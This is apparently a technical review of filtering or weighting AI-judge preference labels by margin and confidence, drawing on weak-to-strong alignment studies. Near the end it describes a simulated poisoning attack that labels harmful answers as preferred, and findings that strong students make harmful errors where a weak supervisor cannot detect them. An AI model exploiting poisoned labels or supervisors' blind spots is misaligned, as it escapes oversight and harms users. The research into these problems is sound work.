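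The reward model also makes mistakes, so the share of wrong labels may not be 20 to 30%. If the reward model is right on 85% of pairs, and its mistakes are independent of those in the labels, then agreement on 75% of pairs implies that about 86% of the labels are right. If it is right on only 75%, the same agreement is possible with perfect labels. Biases shared by the reward model and the labels would make the labels look better than they are. Djuhera and colleagues got broadly similar results with a second reward model, which makes it less likely that a quirk of the first explains them.

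Some of the disagreement between the reward model and the original labels has been attributed to nearly identical answers. That fits HelpSteer, where the score margins cluster around zero. But the reward model disagreed about as often with the labels in UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, where the margins are more spread out. A filter that drops every pair with a negative margin would remove all the pairs in dispute, including those whose original label was right.

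### Wrong by a wide margin

Wrong labels with large margins are the most serious problem for filtering. One example is the pair from Huang and colleagues in the previous section, where a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher. The prompt contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the plot doesn't give the information. It doesn't, so "No answer" is correct, but the reward model scored that reply 5.0 and "Impis" 11.2. An impi is a body of Zulu warriors, so the reward model may have rewarded general knowledge that the prompt had ruled out.

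The *Zulu Dawn* pair's margin of 6.2 is large for this dataset. Two almost identical replies agreeing to play a sentence game differed by 0.7, and a pair about Tabasco sauce, on which the reward model and the policy agreed, differed by 6.9. A threshold high enough to remove the *Zulu Dawn* pair would therefore remove nearly every other pair too. The margin can't be read as a probability of $\sigma(6.2)$, or 0.998, because the study rescaled the scores in similar examples to make them comparable with implicit margins.

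High-margin errors may be fairly common. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the mistakes of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench. The model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average margin of 3.827 and in a few cases by as much as 20. A calibrated judge would be wrong about 2% of the time at a margin of 3.8, and about twice in a billion times at a margin of 20.

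Afsharrad and colleagues reduced the problem by training on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", instead of a simple choice. Their reward model made 282 errors, none with a margin above 2.5. The drop in errors is a real improvement, but the smaller margins are harder to interpret. The method includes a penalty to stop scores growing without limit, and that penalty could also have shrunk the margins of correct labels.

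A few wrong labels with high margins can undo the benefit of a strict filter. For example, the judge might ignore a certain kind of instruction and so mislabel 30 pairs, each with a margin of 3. If these are added to the 1,000 pairs in the first table, keeping margins of 2 and above gives an accuracy of 85%. Raising the cut-off to 3 lowers accuracy to 83%, because the labels this removes are mostly correct and all 30 errors remain. These 30 make up a tenth of the wrong labels before filtering and about three quarters afterwards. They also share a pattern that a policy can learn, which a later section discusses.

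Rescaling the margins by fitting $\sigma(am+b)$ can make the probabilities better calibrated on average, but as long as $a$ is positive, the pairs stay in the same order and the *Zulu Dawn* label stays near the top. Catching that error requires another source of information, such as the policy's implicit margin, which happened to favour the right answer there. Combining several reward models, as in the ten-model measure of preference strength covered later, can help only if they don't all make the same mistake.

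### Overconfident language models

Language models that compare two answers directly are often much too sure of their verdicts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, obtained probabilities for 490 pairs in two ways, by reading the judge's output probabilities for "A" and "B" and by asking the judge to state the probability that A was better.

| Range of probabilities for A | Output probability: average | Output probability: A was better | Stated probability: average | Stated probability: A was better |
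|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the output probability for A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time, and when the output probability strongly favored B, B was better 69% of the time. If a filter kept only these confident verdicts, a third or more of its labels would still be wrong. It would also remove very little, because most of the output probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. The stated probabilities were better, with 76% and 88% of the confident verdicts right. Landesberg suggests that output probabilities mainly reflect how settled the model's answer is by the time it has to write a single letter.

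*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found an even weaker signal in judgments of how relevant search results were. The confidence of Google's Gemma model averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Of the pairs where the models gave contradictory judgments after the order was changed, about 75% had confidence above 0.95 both times.

Other results are more favourable. *CAMEL* (2026) measured confidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the two verdict probabilities, which separates probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.999 that look almost alike on the ordinary scale. Accuracy rose sharply with this measure, and most errors occurred where it was small. The test used examples from the training data, so the result may look better than it would on new examples. Even so, it suggests that overconfident probabilities can sometimes still rank pairs well, in which case a top-N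 filter would work where a fixed threshold of 0.9 would not.

In a larger experiment, Landesberg had GPT-5 grade answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared the grades with stored reference scores. The correlation between GPT-5's margin and whether it was right was only 0.063. One cause may be that GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, which left 66.5% of pairs tied.

GPT-5 could still pick the better answer in many of those ties. In a follow-up, 3,662 pairs had tied grades but different reference scores. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Dropping the ties would have discarded labels about as accurate as those the grammar filter kept. Accuracy in the direct comparisons also rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. Pairs with close reference scores are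 therefore harder to label, but the judge's own grades may be a poor way to find them.

Filtering should be judged by the error rate among the labels it keeps. An average over all pairs can hide that rate, which is one reason *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a score based on accuracy within chosen confidence ranges and on how many verdicts fall inside them. *SCOPE* (2026) lets the user set a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and uses verdicts whose correct answers are known to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below that maximum. The guarantee holds only if the pairs with known answers are representative of the rest. If the judge's most confident verdicts are wrong more often than the maximum allows, the method can meet it only by rejecting almost everything.

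## Does a stronger model learn more from a weak model's confident labels?

Students trained on a weak judge's most confident labels have done better than students trained on all its labels. But few experiments compare the two directly, and the main set of experiments has inconsistent baselines. The advantage of confident labels over human labels may also shrink as students get larger, and the judge's confidence is little help when it labels answers unlike those it learned from.

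### Training on every label

Tao and Li trained students on unfiltered labels for the same HH-RLHF pairs, either from their 125-million-parameter judge, OPT-125M, or from humans. On the independent reward model's scale, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.84 when trained on the weak labels and 4.63 when trained on the human ones. Mistral-7B averaged 7.90 and 7.19, respectively.

OPT-1.3B's lead with weak labels may be noise. Across five other random splits of the data, the model averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, so the gap is less than half a standard deviation (about 0.36). GPT-4 compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts and preferred each about half the time. The weak labels were about as good as the human ones, which is still impressive for such a small judge. Using OPT-1.3B or Llama-3-8B as the judge made little difference.

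As the first section described, removing the pairs on which the judge and the annotators disagreed did not help the student. To test whether random errors would be equally harmless, Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, matching the judge's rate of disagreement with the annotators.

| Labels | All pairs | Only pairs that match the annotators | Only pairs that contradict them |
|---|---|---|---|
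| Weak judge | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.01 |
| Human, with random reversals | 3.91 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

Removing the random errors raised the student's score by 0.66. Random reversals affect clear pairs as often as close ones. Training only on reversed labels left the student with a lower score than the roughly 2.2 it had before any fine-tuning. The judge's disagreements, which were mostly about close pairs, did much less harm.

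Two datasets in the middle column have the same number of pairs, and every label in both matches the annotators' choice. The student scored 0.21 higher when trained on pairs where the weak judge had agreed with the annotators than when trained on a random selection. Pairs that a weak judge gets right tend to have a clearer winner, so the student may learn more from clear pairs even when all the labels are correct. But the 0.21 difference is well within the variation between data splits.

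### Keeping the most confident 30%

Afzali and colleagues tested whether using the judge's confidence could improve on this method. They trained OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B as a reward model on 30% of the human labels, then used it to label the other 70% of the pairs. The OPT students had 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and the Qwen students had 1.5 to 14 billion. They first trained each student to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs, mostly with DPO.

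Afzali and colleagues ran the filter experiments on HH-RLHF, which has one set of pairs about harmlessness and another about helpfulness. They trained on each set separately and on both together. The table gives the average gold reward accuracy, where 50% means the trained student did no better than its starting checkpoint.

| Training labels | OPT, 125M judge and 1.3B student | Qwen, 0.5B judge and 7B student |
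|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Most confident 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| All weak labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Human labels | 65.7 | 60.4 |

Accuracy rises as the filter gets stricter, but unevenly. Dropping the least confident quarter of the labels, which includes the near ties, added only 0.6 points for OPT and 0.2 for Qwen. Going from the top half to the top 30% added 2.2 points for OPT and 2.9 for Qwen. So most of the benefit came from keeping only the clearest pairs, and the near ties seem to have done little harm.

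Less training is another possible explanation. The judge labelled about 49,500 of the combined dataset's 70,781 pairs, and the strictest filter kept about 14,900 of those. Every student made five passes through its data, so students trained on the strictest subset had less than a third as many updates as those trained on all the judge's labels. If those students trained for too long, a smaller dataset could help regardless of which pairs it contained. Comparing the top 30% with a random 30% would separate the effect of confidence from the effect of less training, but the published comparison has no random subset.

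In one pair, both answers to a question about George Bush and Iraq are "You're welcome." The judge's confidence was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a confidence filter would rightly drop the pair. In another pair, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes. The judge preferred "You can download it from your browser." to an answer that gave a web address, with a confidence of 0.9999. A confidence filter would keep this label, although the annotator had chosen the other answer and it is hard to see why anyone would be so sure.

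The judges took few resources to train and were only moderately accurate. Increasing the share of human labels used to train OPT-125M from 10% to 30% raised its average agreement with annotators from 60.4% to 64.8%, but a further increase to 50% added almost nothing. A Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters reached 65.7% agreement, compared with 62.5% for one with 0.5 billion.

### Is weighting better than filtering?

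Afzali and colleagues prefer weighting labels by the confidence weight $C$ to filtering them, and call their method confidence-weighted preference optimization. Across the two student models and three versions of HH-RLHF, weighting averaged 72.3. Filtering averaged 68.5 when it kept the top 30% of labels and 67.5 when it kept the top 40%.

Weighting beat both filters in all six cases, but more than half of its total lead over the top-30% filter came from one case. The Qwen student trained on the helpfulness data scored 70.8 with weighting and 58.7 with that filter. In the other five cases, the average lead was 2.1 points. Weighting also doesn't require choosing a cut-off. The top-30% filter beat the top-40% filter in four of the six cases, with no consistent pattern by dataset. On the helpfulness data, for example, 30% was better for OPT and 40% for Qwen.

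The table gives the Qwen student's scores with $C$ and the three alternative formulas:

| Weight for a pair with margin $m$ | Average gold reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| $2(\sigma(m) - 0.5)$ | 72.7 |
| $\min(0.2m, 1)$ | 70.1 |
| $\sigma(m)$ | 69.4 |
| $\min(m, 1)$ | 68.4 |

The formula $\min(m,1)$ came last even though it gives ties no weight. Unlike the two best formulas, it gives moderate and large margins the same weight. That fits the filter results, where emphasizing clear pairs seemed to matter more than removing near ties. But each formula was run only once, and the differences among the bottom three are small.

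A more serious problem with comparing weighting and filtering is that their baselines do not match. On the combined HH-RLHF data, the paper reports the filtering results beside human-label baselines of 64.4 for OPT-1.3B and 61.8 for Qwen-7B. Elsewhere, it reports the weighting results beside human-label baselines of 71.5 and 71.1 for the same students. Relative to these baselines, filtering gained 3.3 points for OPT and 9.5 for Qwen, while weighting lost 1.6 points for OPT and gained 4.1 for Qwen.

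The results for $\sigma(m)$ also suggest that the experiments differed in some other way. This weight only varies between 0.5 and 1, so using it should give results close to those without weighting. Yet it averaged 69.4 with the Qwen student, compared with 60.8 for unweighted labels in the filter experiments, and the difference on the helpfulness data was 15.5 points. There is no good reason to rank filtering above weighting, or the reverse, until someone runs both with identical settings.

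### Do these labels beat human ones?

Afzali and colleagues report that their largest students scored 5% higher on average (a relative gain, equal to 3.3 points of gold reward accuracy) when trained on weighted weak labels than on human labels. The average covers three training losses: DPO, IPO (a variant meant to reduce overfitting) and rDPO (a variant that allows for mislabelled pairs). The weighted labels did better in 17 of 18 comparisons, but in six of the 18 the "human" labels came from GPT-4's ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. Against labels from people, the weak labels did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

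Their best-known claim is that a judge trained on 20% of the human labels can label data for a student that then outperforms one trained on all the human labels. The two students scored 70.3 and 69.7 in that experiment. With a judge trained on 30% of the labels, students mostly did better than with full human labelling, but OPT-1.3B scored 69.9 on the combined HH-RLHF data, compared with 71.9 for full human labelling.

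The filter's advantage also depends on which human baseline it is compared with. Across the three versions of HH-RLHF, students trained on the full set of human labels averaged 70.4 for OPT and 65.6 for Qwen, while those trained on the top 30% of weak labels averaged 70.0 and 66.9. Against this baseline, the filter is 0.4 points worse for OPT and 1.3 points better for Qwen, instead of 4.4 and 6.4 points better.

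Each result comes from a single training run. To estimate the uncertainty, Afzali and colleagues split the test prompts into three subsets and measured how much the score varied between them. The standard deviations ranged from 0.3 to 5.3 points. On HH-RLHF, for example, Qwen-14B averaged 81.5 with weighted labels and 79.8 with human labels, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 1.4. Many of the individual wins are therefore too small to trust, and this method does not measure how much a second training run would change the result. Winning 11 of 12 comparisons is better evidence, although the comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same judges and datasets.

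Gold reward accuracy may favour the weak labels because it compares each student with its own starting checkpoint, and these checkpoints seem to differ between the groups. Each student begins by imitating preferred answers, which people chose for the human-label group and the judge chose for the weak-label group. If imitating the judge's choices produces a worse checkpoint, the later improvement looks larger. For example, suppose a trained student from each group writes answers that score 5, but the human-label student's checkpoint scored 5.5 and the weak-label student's scored 4. The metric counts a loss for the first student and a win for the second. Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered weak labels avoid this problem if both students start from the same checkpoint.

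Afzali and colleagues also compared two trained Qwen-7B students directly. On all four datasets, the independent reward model scored the student trained on weighted weak labels higher more than half the time. This comparison avoids the problem of different starting points but still relies on the same reward model. GPT-4's judgments provide some independent support, since with the largest students its average win rates were about four points higher for weighted labels than for human ones. The printed GPT-4 prompts always put the trained student's answer first, so position bias may have affected the absolute win rates, but it should have affected both groups similarly.

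Another result casts doubt on gold reward accuracy as a measure of label quality. The judges that Afzali and colleagues trained with Tao and Li's DPO method agreed with people only about 52% of the time on the combined HH-RLHF data, barely better than guessing. Yet students trained on these judges' labels averaged 61.2 for OPT and 68.1 for Qwen on this metric, slightly above the 59.9 and 67.3 for human labels. Tao and Li measured 60.6% agreement for their own judge, so the 52% may be an underestimate. If it is correct, gold reward accuracy barely separates human labels from near-random ones, and a higher score than human labels is weak evidence that a judge's labels are better.

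The evidence supports the claim that a small judge can replace most of the human labelling on these datasets with little loss. Showing that the judge's labels are better than human ones would require repeated runs, a shared baseline and people to compare the answers.

### Larger students gain less

In the Qwen family, with the judge fixed at half a billion parameters, the advantage of weighted weak labels over human labels shrank steadily as the student got larger. The table shows the results on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries.

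| Qwen student | HH-RLHF, human | HH-RLHF, weighted | Gain | TL;DR, human | TL;DR, weighted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 53.4 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 8.5 |
| 3B | 66.0 | 73.3 | 7.3 | 55.0 | 62.7 | 7.7 |
| 7B | 71.1 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 3.2 |
| 14B | 78.8 | 80.6 | 1.8 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 1.8 |

The pattern is less regular for OPT. On HH-RLHF, the gain was largest for the 6.7B student, at 11.5 points, and the 1.3B student did worse with the weak labels than with human ones. On TL;DR, the gain fell from 5.8 points for the 1.3B student to −0.4 for the 13B student.

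Afzali and colleagues point out that a larger student starts from a better checkpoint, which leaves less room for improvement. This does not fit the Qwen results very well, because the 14B student improved on its checkpoint more often than any smaller one, whichever labels it used. Another possible explanation is that larger students are less affected by bad labels. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, and if that holds here, the confidence weight has less to correct.

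The 14B student also scored slightly higher on HH-RLHF with Tao and Li's unweighted labels (81.4) than with weighted ones (80.6). Unweighted labels led by 1.8 points on questions from Reddit's engineering forum and by 1.4 points on questions from its philosophy forum. Where weighted labels do better, some of the gain comes from the more accurate model that produced them. That reward model agreed with people about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, while the judge that produced the unweighted labels agreed 52% of the time.

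The method is meant for students much stronger than their judge, but the benefit is already small for the 14B student, which is 28 times the size of its judge. Results from two model families are not enough to establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect large gains for much bigger students.

### Labelling the student's own answers

In the experiments so far, the judge labelled answers from a fixed dataset. In on-policy training, the student writes two new answers to each prompt, the judge labels them, and the student trains on the labelled answers before writing more. Afzali and colleagues tried this with Qwen-3B as the student.

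| Judge and method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Weak judge, weighted labels | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Weak judge, Tao and Li's method | 56.3 | 44.1 |

Afzali and colleagues attribute the weak judge's failure to its training data. The judge had learned from pairs in the fixed dataset, and when they mapped the text of the answers, the student's new answers fell in a different region from the ones the judge had seen. The judge's size does not explain the failure, because the dedicated reward model also had about half a billion parameters. On TL;DR, training made the student worse than its starting checkpoint more often than better.

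Confidence weighting did about as badly as Tao and Li's method, scoring slightly lower on one dataset and slightly higher on the other. If the judge were less confident on unfamiliar answers, its wrong labels would have small margins and weighting would reduce their effect. The result suggests that the judge instead remained confident in many of its wrong labels. If so, a filter based on the same margins would keep them too.

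On-policy training did worse than training on the fixed dataset, but it is less clear by how much. The paper's direct comparison gives fixed-dataset results of 61.3 on HH-RLHF and 56.6 on TL;DR. Elsewhere in the paper, those same figures are the results for OPT-13B, and the Qwen-3B results are 73.3 and 62.7. If the comparison includes the OPT-13B figures by mistake, the true losses from on-policy training are about 18 points on HH-RLHF and 17 on TL;DR, instead of 6 and 10.

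### Skewed and poisoned training data

The judge's training data can also cause problems when the answers are familiar. Afzali and colleagues trained judges on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness labels, then had each judge label the same evenly mixed dataset for a Qwen-7B student.

| Judge's training data | Harmlessness, weighted | Harmlessness, Tao and Li | Helpfulness, weighted | Helpfulness, Tao and Li |
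|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 60.5 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| 80% harmlessness | 61.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 54.8 |
| 80% helpfulness | 56.1 | 52.2 | 67.1 | 62.4 |

The students did worse on the objective that was underrepresented in the judge's training data. When only a fifth of that data concerned harmlessness, the weighted student lost 4.4 points on harmlessness and the student trained with Tao and Li's unweighted method lost 4.9. The corresponding losses on helpfulness were 3.1 and 4.1. Afzali and colleagues describe the unweighted method as substantially more sensitive to the mixture, but differences of 0.5 and 1.0 points between single runs are weak evidence for that.

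They also simulated an attack on the human labels. They took harmlessness pairs with a large reward difference between the two answers, labelled the harmful answer as better, and added them to the judge's helpfulness data. As the share of poisoned pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the student's gold reward accuracy on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3 to 65.1 with weighting and from 70.1 to 62.2 without it.

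Weighting only roughly halved the damage. A judge's confidence reflects the preferences it has learned, so consistent false labels can make it confident in the wrong answer. Because the attack used pairs with obvious differences, the judge may well have learned to favour harmful answers by a wide margin. If so, any confidence threshold that removed the bad labels would also remove many good ones.

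### Weak judges in other studies

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method that uses weak models' preferences without a threshold. A group of weak models scores several answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest combined scores become the chosen and rejected answers. The effect is similar to filtering by margin, because the method picks the most widely separated pair for each prompt, but it keeps every prompt.

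Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, do without preference labels for the student. They first train a weak model on preferences, then measure how far this training moved the log-probability of each answer. The student learns to reproduce the same shift on a larger scale, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\big(\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{strong}}(y) - \Delta_{\text{weak}}(y)\big)^2$$

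where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in log-probability, $|y|$ is the length of the answer, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value they used for dialogue, a shift of 0.3 in the weak model becomes a target of 3 for the student. If the weak model barely distinguishes two answers, their targets are nearly equal, so a close call stays a close call. On dialogue prompts from HH-RLHF, a 7B student trained this way from a 1.5B model had a higher win rate than the same student trained with DPO on the original preference pairs. Zhu and colleagues found DPO difficult to tune, however, so their baseline may not have been the best possible.

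Most of these experiments tested the students on prompts from the same dataset as their training pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on other datasets. It used judges with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters to train reward models with 8 billion parameters on soft labels, which preserve the judge's uncertainty.

On the dataset they had trained on, these students were on average 1.0 point less accurate than the ceiling set by strong models trained on correct labels, and on other datasets they were 6.4 points below it. Only about 1.2 points of the larger gap came from the weak labels, and the rest remained even when the student learned from correct ones. A gain of a few points on one dataset may therefore be weak evidence of performance on another, and Afzali and colleagues do not report how students trained with their confidence filter perform on datasets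 they weren't trained on. Le and colleagues also tried a training loss that encourages the student to be confident in its own predictions. On average it did about as well as plain soft labels, but it uses the student's confidence, so the result doesn't show whether the judge's confidence is useful.

It is also unclear how a student trained on filtered labels will behave on the kinds of prompt where the judge was unsure. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, trained students on a weak model's harmlessness labels while also giving them a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. They looked for harmful errors in cases that the strong model could judge confidently and the weak one could not. Such errors appeared in almost all their experiments and became more common as the gap between the models grew. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not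 reduce them. Most real filters would select labels less accurately, since they cannot identify which confident labels are correct.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem without adding a conflicting goal. They counted the student's errors in which its confidence in the right answer was below 0.25 while the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They tested four training methods on two datasets, and the problem was severe in only one of the eight settings, where these cases made up 45.7% of the student's errors. In the other seven, they made up between 0.2% and 16.2%.

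Their definition of confidence makes these figures difficult to interpret. It applies the logistic function to the difference in average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Confidence falls below 0.25 only when the right answer's tokens are, on average, less than a third as probable as the wrong answer's. Most models rarely separate two fluent answers by that much, so the weak model may count as unsure on nearly every pair. The measure would then mostly reflect how extreme the student's probabilities are, which would also explain its rank correlation of 0.93 with the variance of the student's confidence. Osooli and colleagues did not test a filter, so we cannot tell from their results whether dropping the weak model's uncertain labels would make these errors rarer or more common.

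## When do large-margin pairs train a better policy than the full dataset?

A small set of large-margin pairs can train a better policy than the full dataset, but selecting pairs by score margin alone doesn't reliably find such a set. Combining the score margin with a second signal, such as the implicit margin, works more consistently. Most of the experiments in this section use a capable judge, so they test pair selection without the problems of weak labels.

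### Top, middle and bottom of the range

Deng and colleagues compared ways of selecting 2,000-pair subsets from TL;DR, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset with DPO and used an eight-billion-parameter reward model to compute score margins. After removing extreme outliers, they selected the pairs with the largest margins, a random sample with margins between −1 and 1, and the pairs with the most negative margins, where the reward model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. They made the same three selections with implicit margins. The table shows win rates as judged by GPT-4.

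| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest score margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Score margins near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative score margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Random pairs | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
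| All pairs | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the largest score margins beat training on the full dataset by 29.5 points. But training on 2,000 random pairs also beat the full dataset, by about 10 points, so roughly a third of the gain did not depend on selecting pairs by margin.

On HH-RLHF, training on the pairs with the largest score margins gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs. The 2-point gap is within the sampling error for 400 test prompts, but the same subset trailed the full dataset by almost 10 points. Deng and colleagues suggest that the kind of preference HH-RLHF records was out of distribution for the reward model. Selecting by implicit margin worked well on HH-RLHF, perhaps because the margin came from a model trained on pairs from the same dataset. On TL;DR, selecting by implicit margin gave worse pairs than random selection.

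Filtering may help less than these results suggest when an AI judge filters its own labels. People labelled TL;DR and HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so the reward model could disagree with the labels and produce negative margins. Keeping only large positive margins removes these disputed labels as well as the near ties, and the disputed labels did much more damage. A judge that filters its own labels has no negative margins to remove. It can drop only near ties, and on TL;DR the near ties trained a slightly better policy than the full dataset did.

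Deng and colleagues then trained larger students on subsets of 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data. The students were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Llama-3-8B base model that they had first taught to follow instructions. The pairs came from two datasets, UltraFeedback and Llama-UltraFeedback. Llama-UltraFeedback uses the same prompts, but the Instruct model wrote five answers to each, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions.

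| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest score margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| Both margins combined | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
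| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

Training on pairs selected by score margin gave a lower win rate than training on the full dataset in both UltraFeedback comparisons and a higher one in both Llama-UltraFeedback comparisons. None of the four differences exceeds 3 points, and the sampling error of a single win rate on 805 prompts is about 1.5 points. The selected pairs beat random pairs much more clearly, by 3.5 to 9.5 points. Selecting by score margin therefore did find useful pairs, but its main benefit here was to match the full dataset with a tenth of the training.

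### Combining two margins

The combined method did better than the full dataset in all four columns. It first rescales each margin to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, using the clipping formula given earlier, and treats $p_i$ as the probability that the label is right. With $K$ margins, the combined probability is

$$P = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i + \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1-p_i)}$$

and the developer keeps the pairs with the highest $P$. This is Bayes' rule for independent pieces of evidence, starting from even odds. Independence is a strong assumption, but it is more plausible for a score margin and an implicit margin, which correlate only weakly, than for two similar reward models.

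Deng and colleagues set the lower clipping limit to −2 and choose the upper limit from the data. Suppose the upper limit is 6 for both margins. A pair with margins of 5 and 0 gets probabilities of 0.875 and 0.25, which combine to 0.70. A pair with two margins of 3 gets 0.625 twice, which combines to 0.74. Two moderate margins can therefore score higher than one large margin and a tie. A margin of −2 or lower gets a probability of 0, which makes the combined probability 0 too, unless the other margin is at its upper limit, in which case the formula is undefined.

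A margin of 0 should leave the odds unchanged, but it gets 0.25 here because 0 is not halfway between −2 and 6. A tie therefore counts as evidence against the label, which makes the filter stricter, as Deng and colleagues wanted.

The combined method gained the most on TL;DR, where it reached a win rate of 83.25 with 2,000 pairs, compared with 66.25 for the score margin and 30.75 for the implicit margin. On UltraFeedback it scored 91.68, barely more than the score margin alone, and on HH-RLHF it scored 90.25, slightly less than the full dataset. In the AlpacaEval comparisons, it beat the full dataset by an average of 2.4 points with a correction for answer length and 3.8 without it.

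The benefit varied widely among other students. Training on the best 10% of the data instead of all of it raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.0 to 26.0 for Mistral-7B and from 39.7 to 46.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 50.0 to 50.2 for Qwen2.5-14B. The benefit also shrank for larger students in the previous section, although one 14B model is weak evidence for a trend.

The method also helped when the policy generated new answers in each round of training. In each of three rounds, Deng and colleagues sampled answers to 20,000 prompts and kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. The base model's final length-controlled win rate was 32.3 with filtering and 29.0 without it, and the Instruct model's was 48.5 with filtering and 44.5 without it. After the first round, however, the filtered base model was slightly behind the unfiltered one.

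Training on only large-margin pairs can degrade the policy if it moves too far from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 weakens the pull toward that model, and with the lower value, policies trained on the 6,000 largest-margin pairs sometimes wrote repeated or garbled text. Their win rates fell by more than 10 points. For Mistral, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −400 to −1,400, while that of the rejected answers fell from −600 to −4,600. The implicit margin therefore grew greatly, although the policy had become less likely to write the chosen answers. Using a lower learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented the problem.

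### Large score margins, small implicit margins

Deng and colleagues keep pairs with large implicit margins. Yang and colleagues recommend small ones, because a small implicit margin suggests that the policy still has something to learn. Huang and colleagues point out that the usual rules, which favour large score margins and small implicit margins, can conflict on the same pair. Both margins are large for the pair about Tabasco sauce, so the first rule would keep it and the second would drop it.

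Their solution starts from a property of DPO. At the optimum, the policy's implicit margin equals the reward model's score margin, so the gap between them measures how much is left to learn. They call this gap the alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the policy's implicit reward. The usual implicit reward is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues instead use $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. A small $\beta$ makes the ranking depend almost entirely on the score margin, and a large one makes it depend on the implicit margin.

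The absolute values protect against some wrong labels. In the *Zulu Dawn* example, where the reward model and the policy disagreed, subtracting the signed margins would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this wrong label would be among the first kept. With absolute values, the result is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the formula also rejects pairs where the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong, and the policy could learn the most from those pairs.

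Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. Selecting pairs by alignment potential also did better than selecting them by either margin alone. These comparisons hold the amount of data constant, but they don't include the full dataset.

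In a later experiment, a Gemma model trained on 30,000 selected pairs beat one trained on the full set of about 60,000 by 2.3 points. However, some of the selected pairs used new prompts that a language model had written by modifying old ones, so the gain could come from those prompts as well as from the selection.

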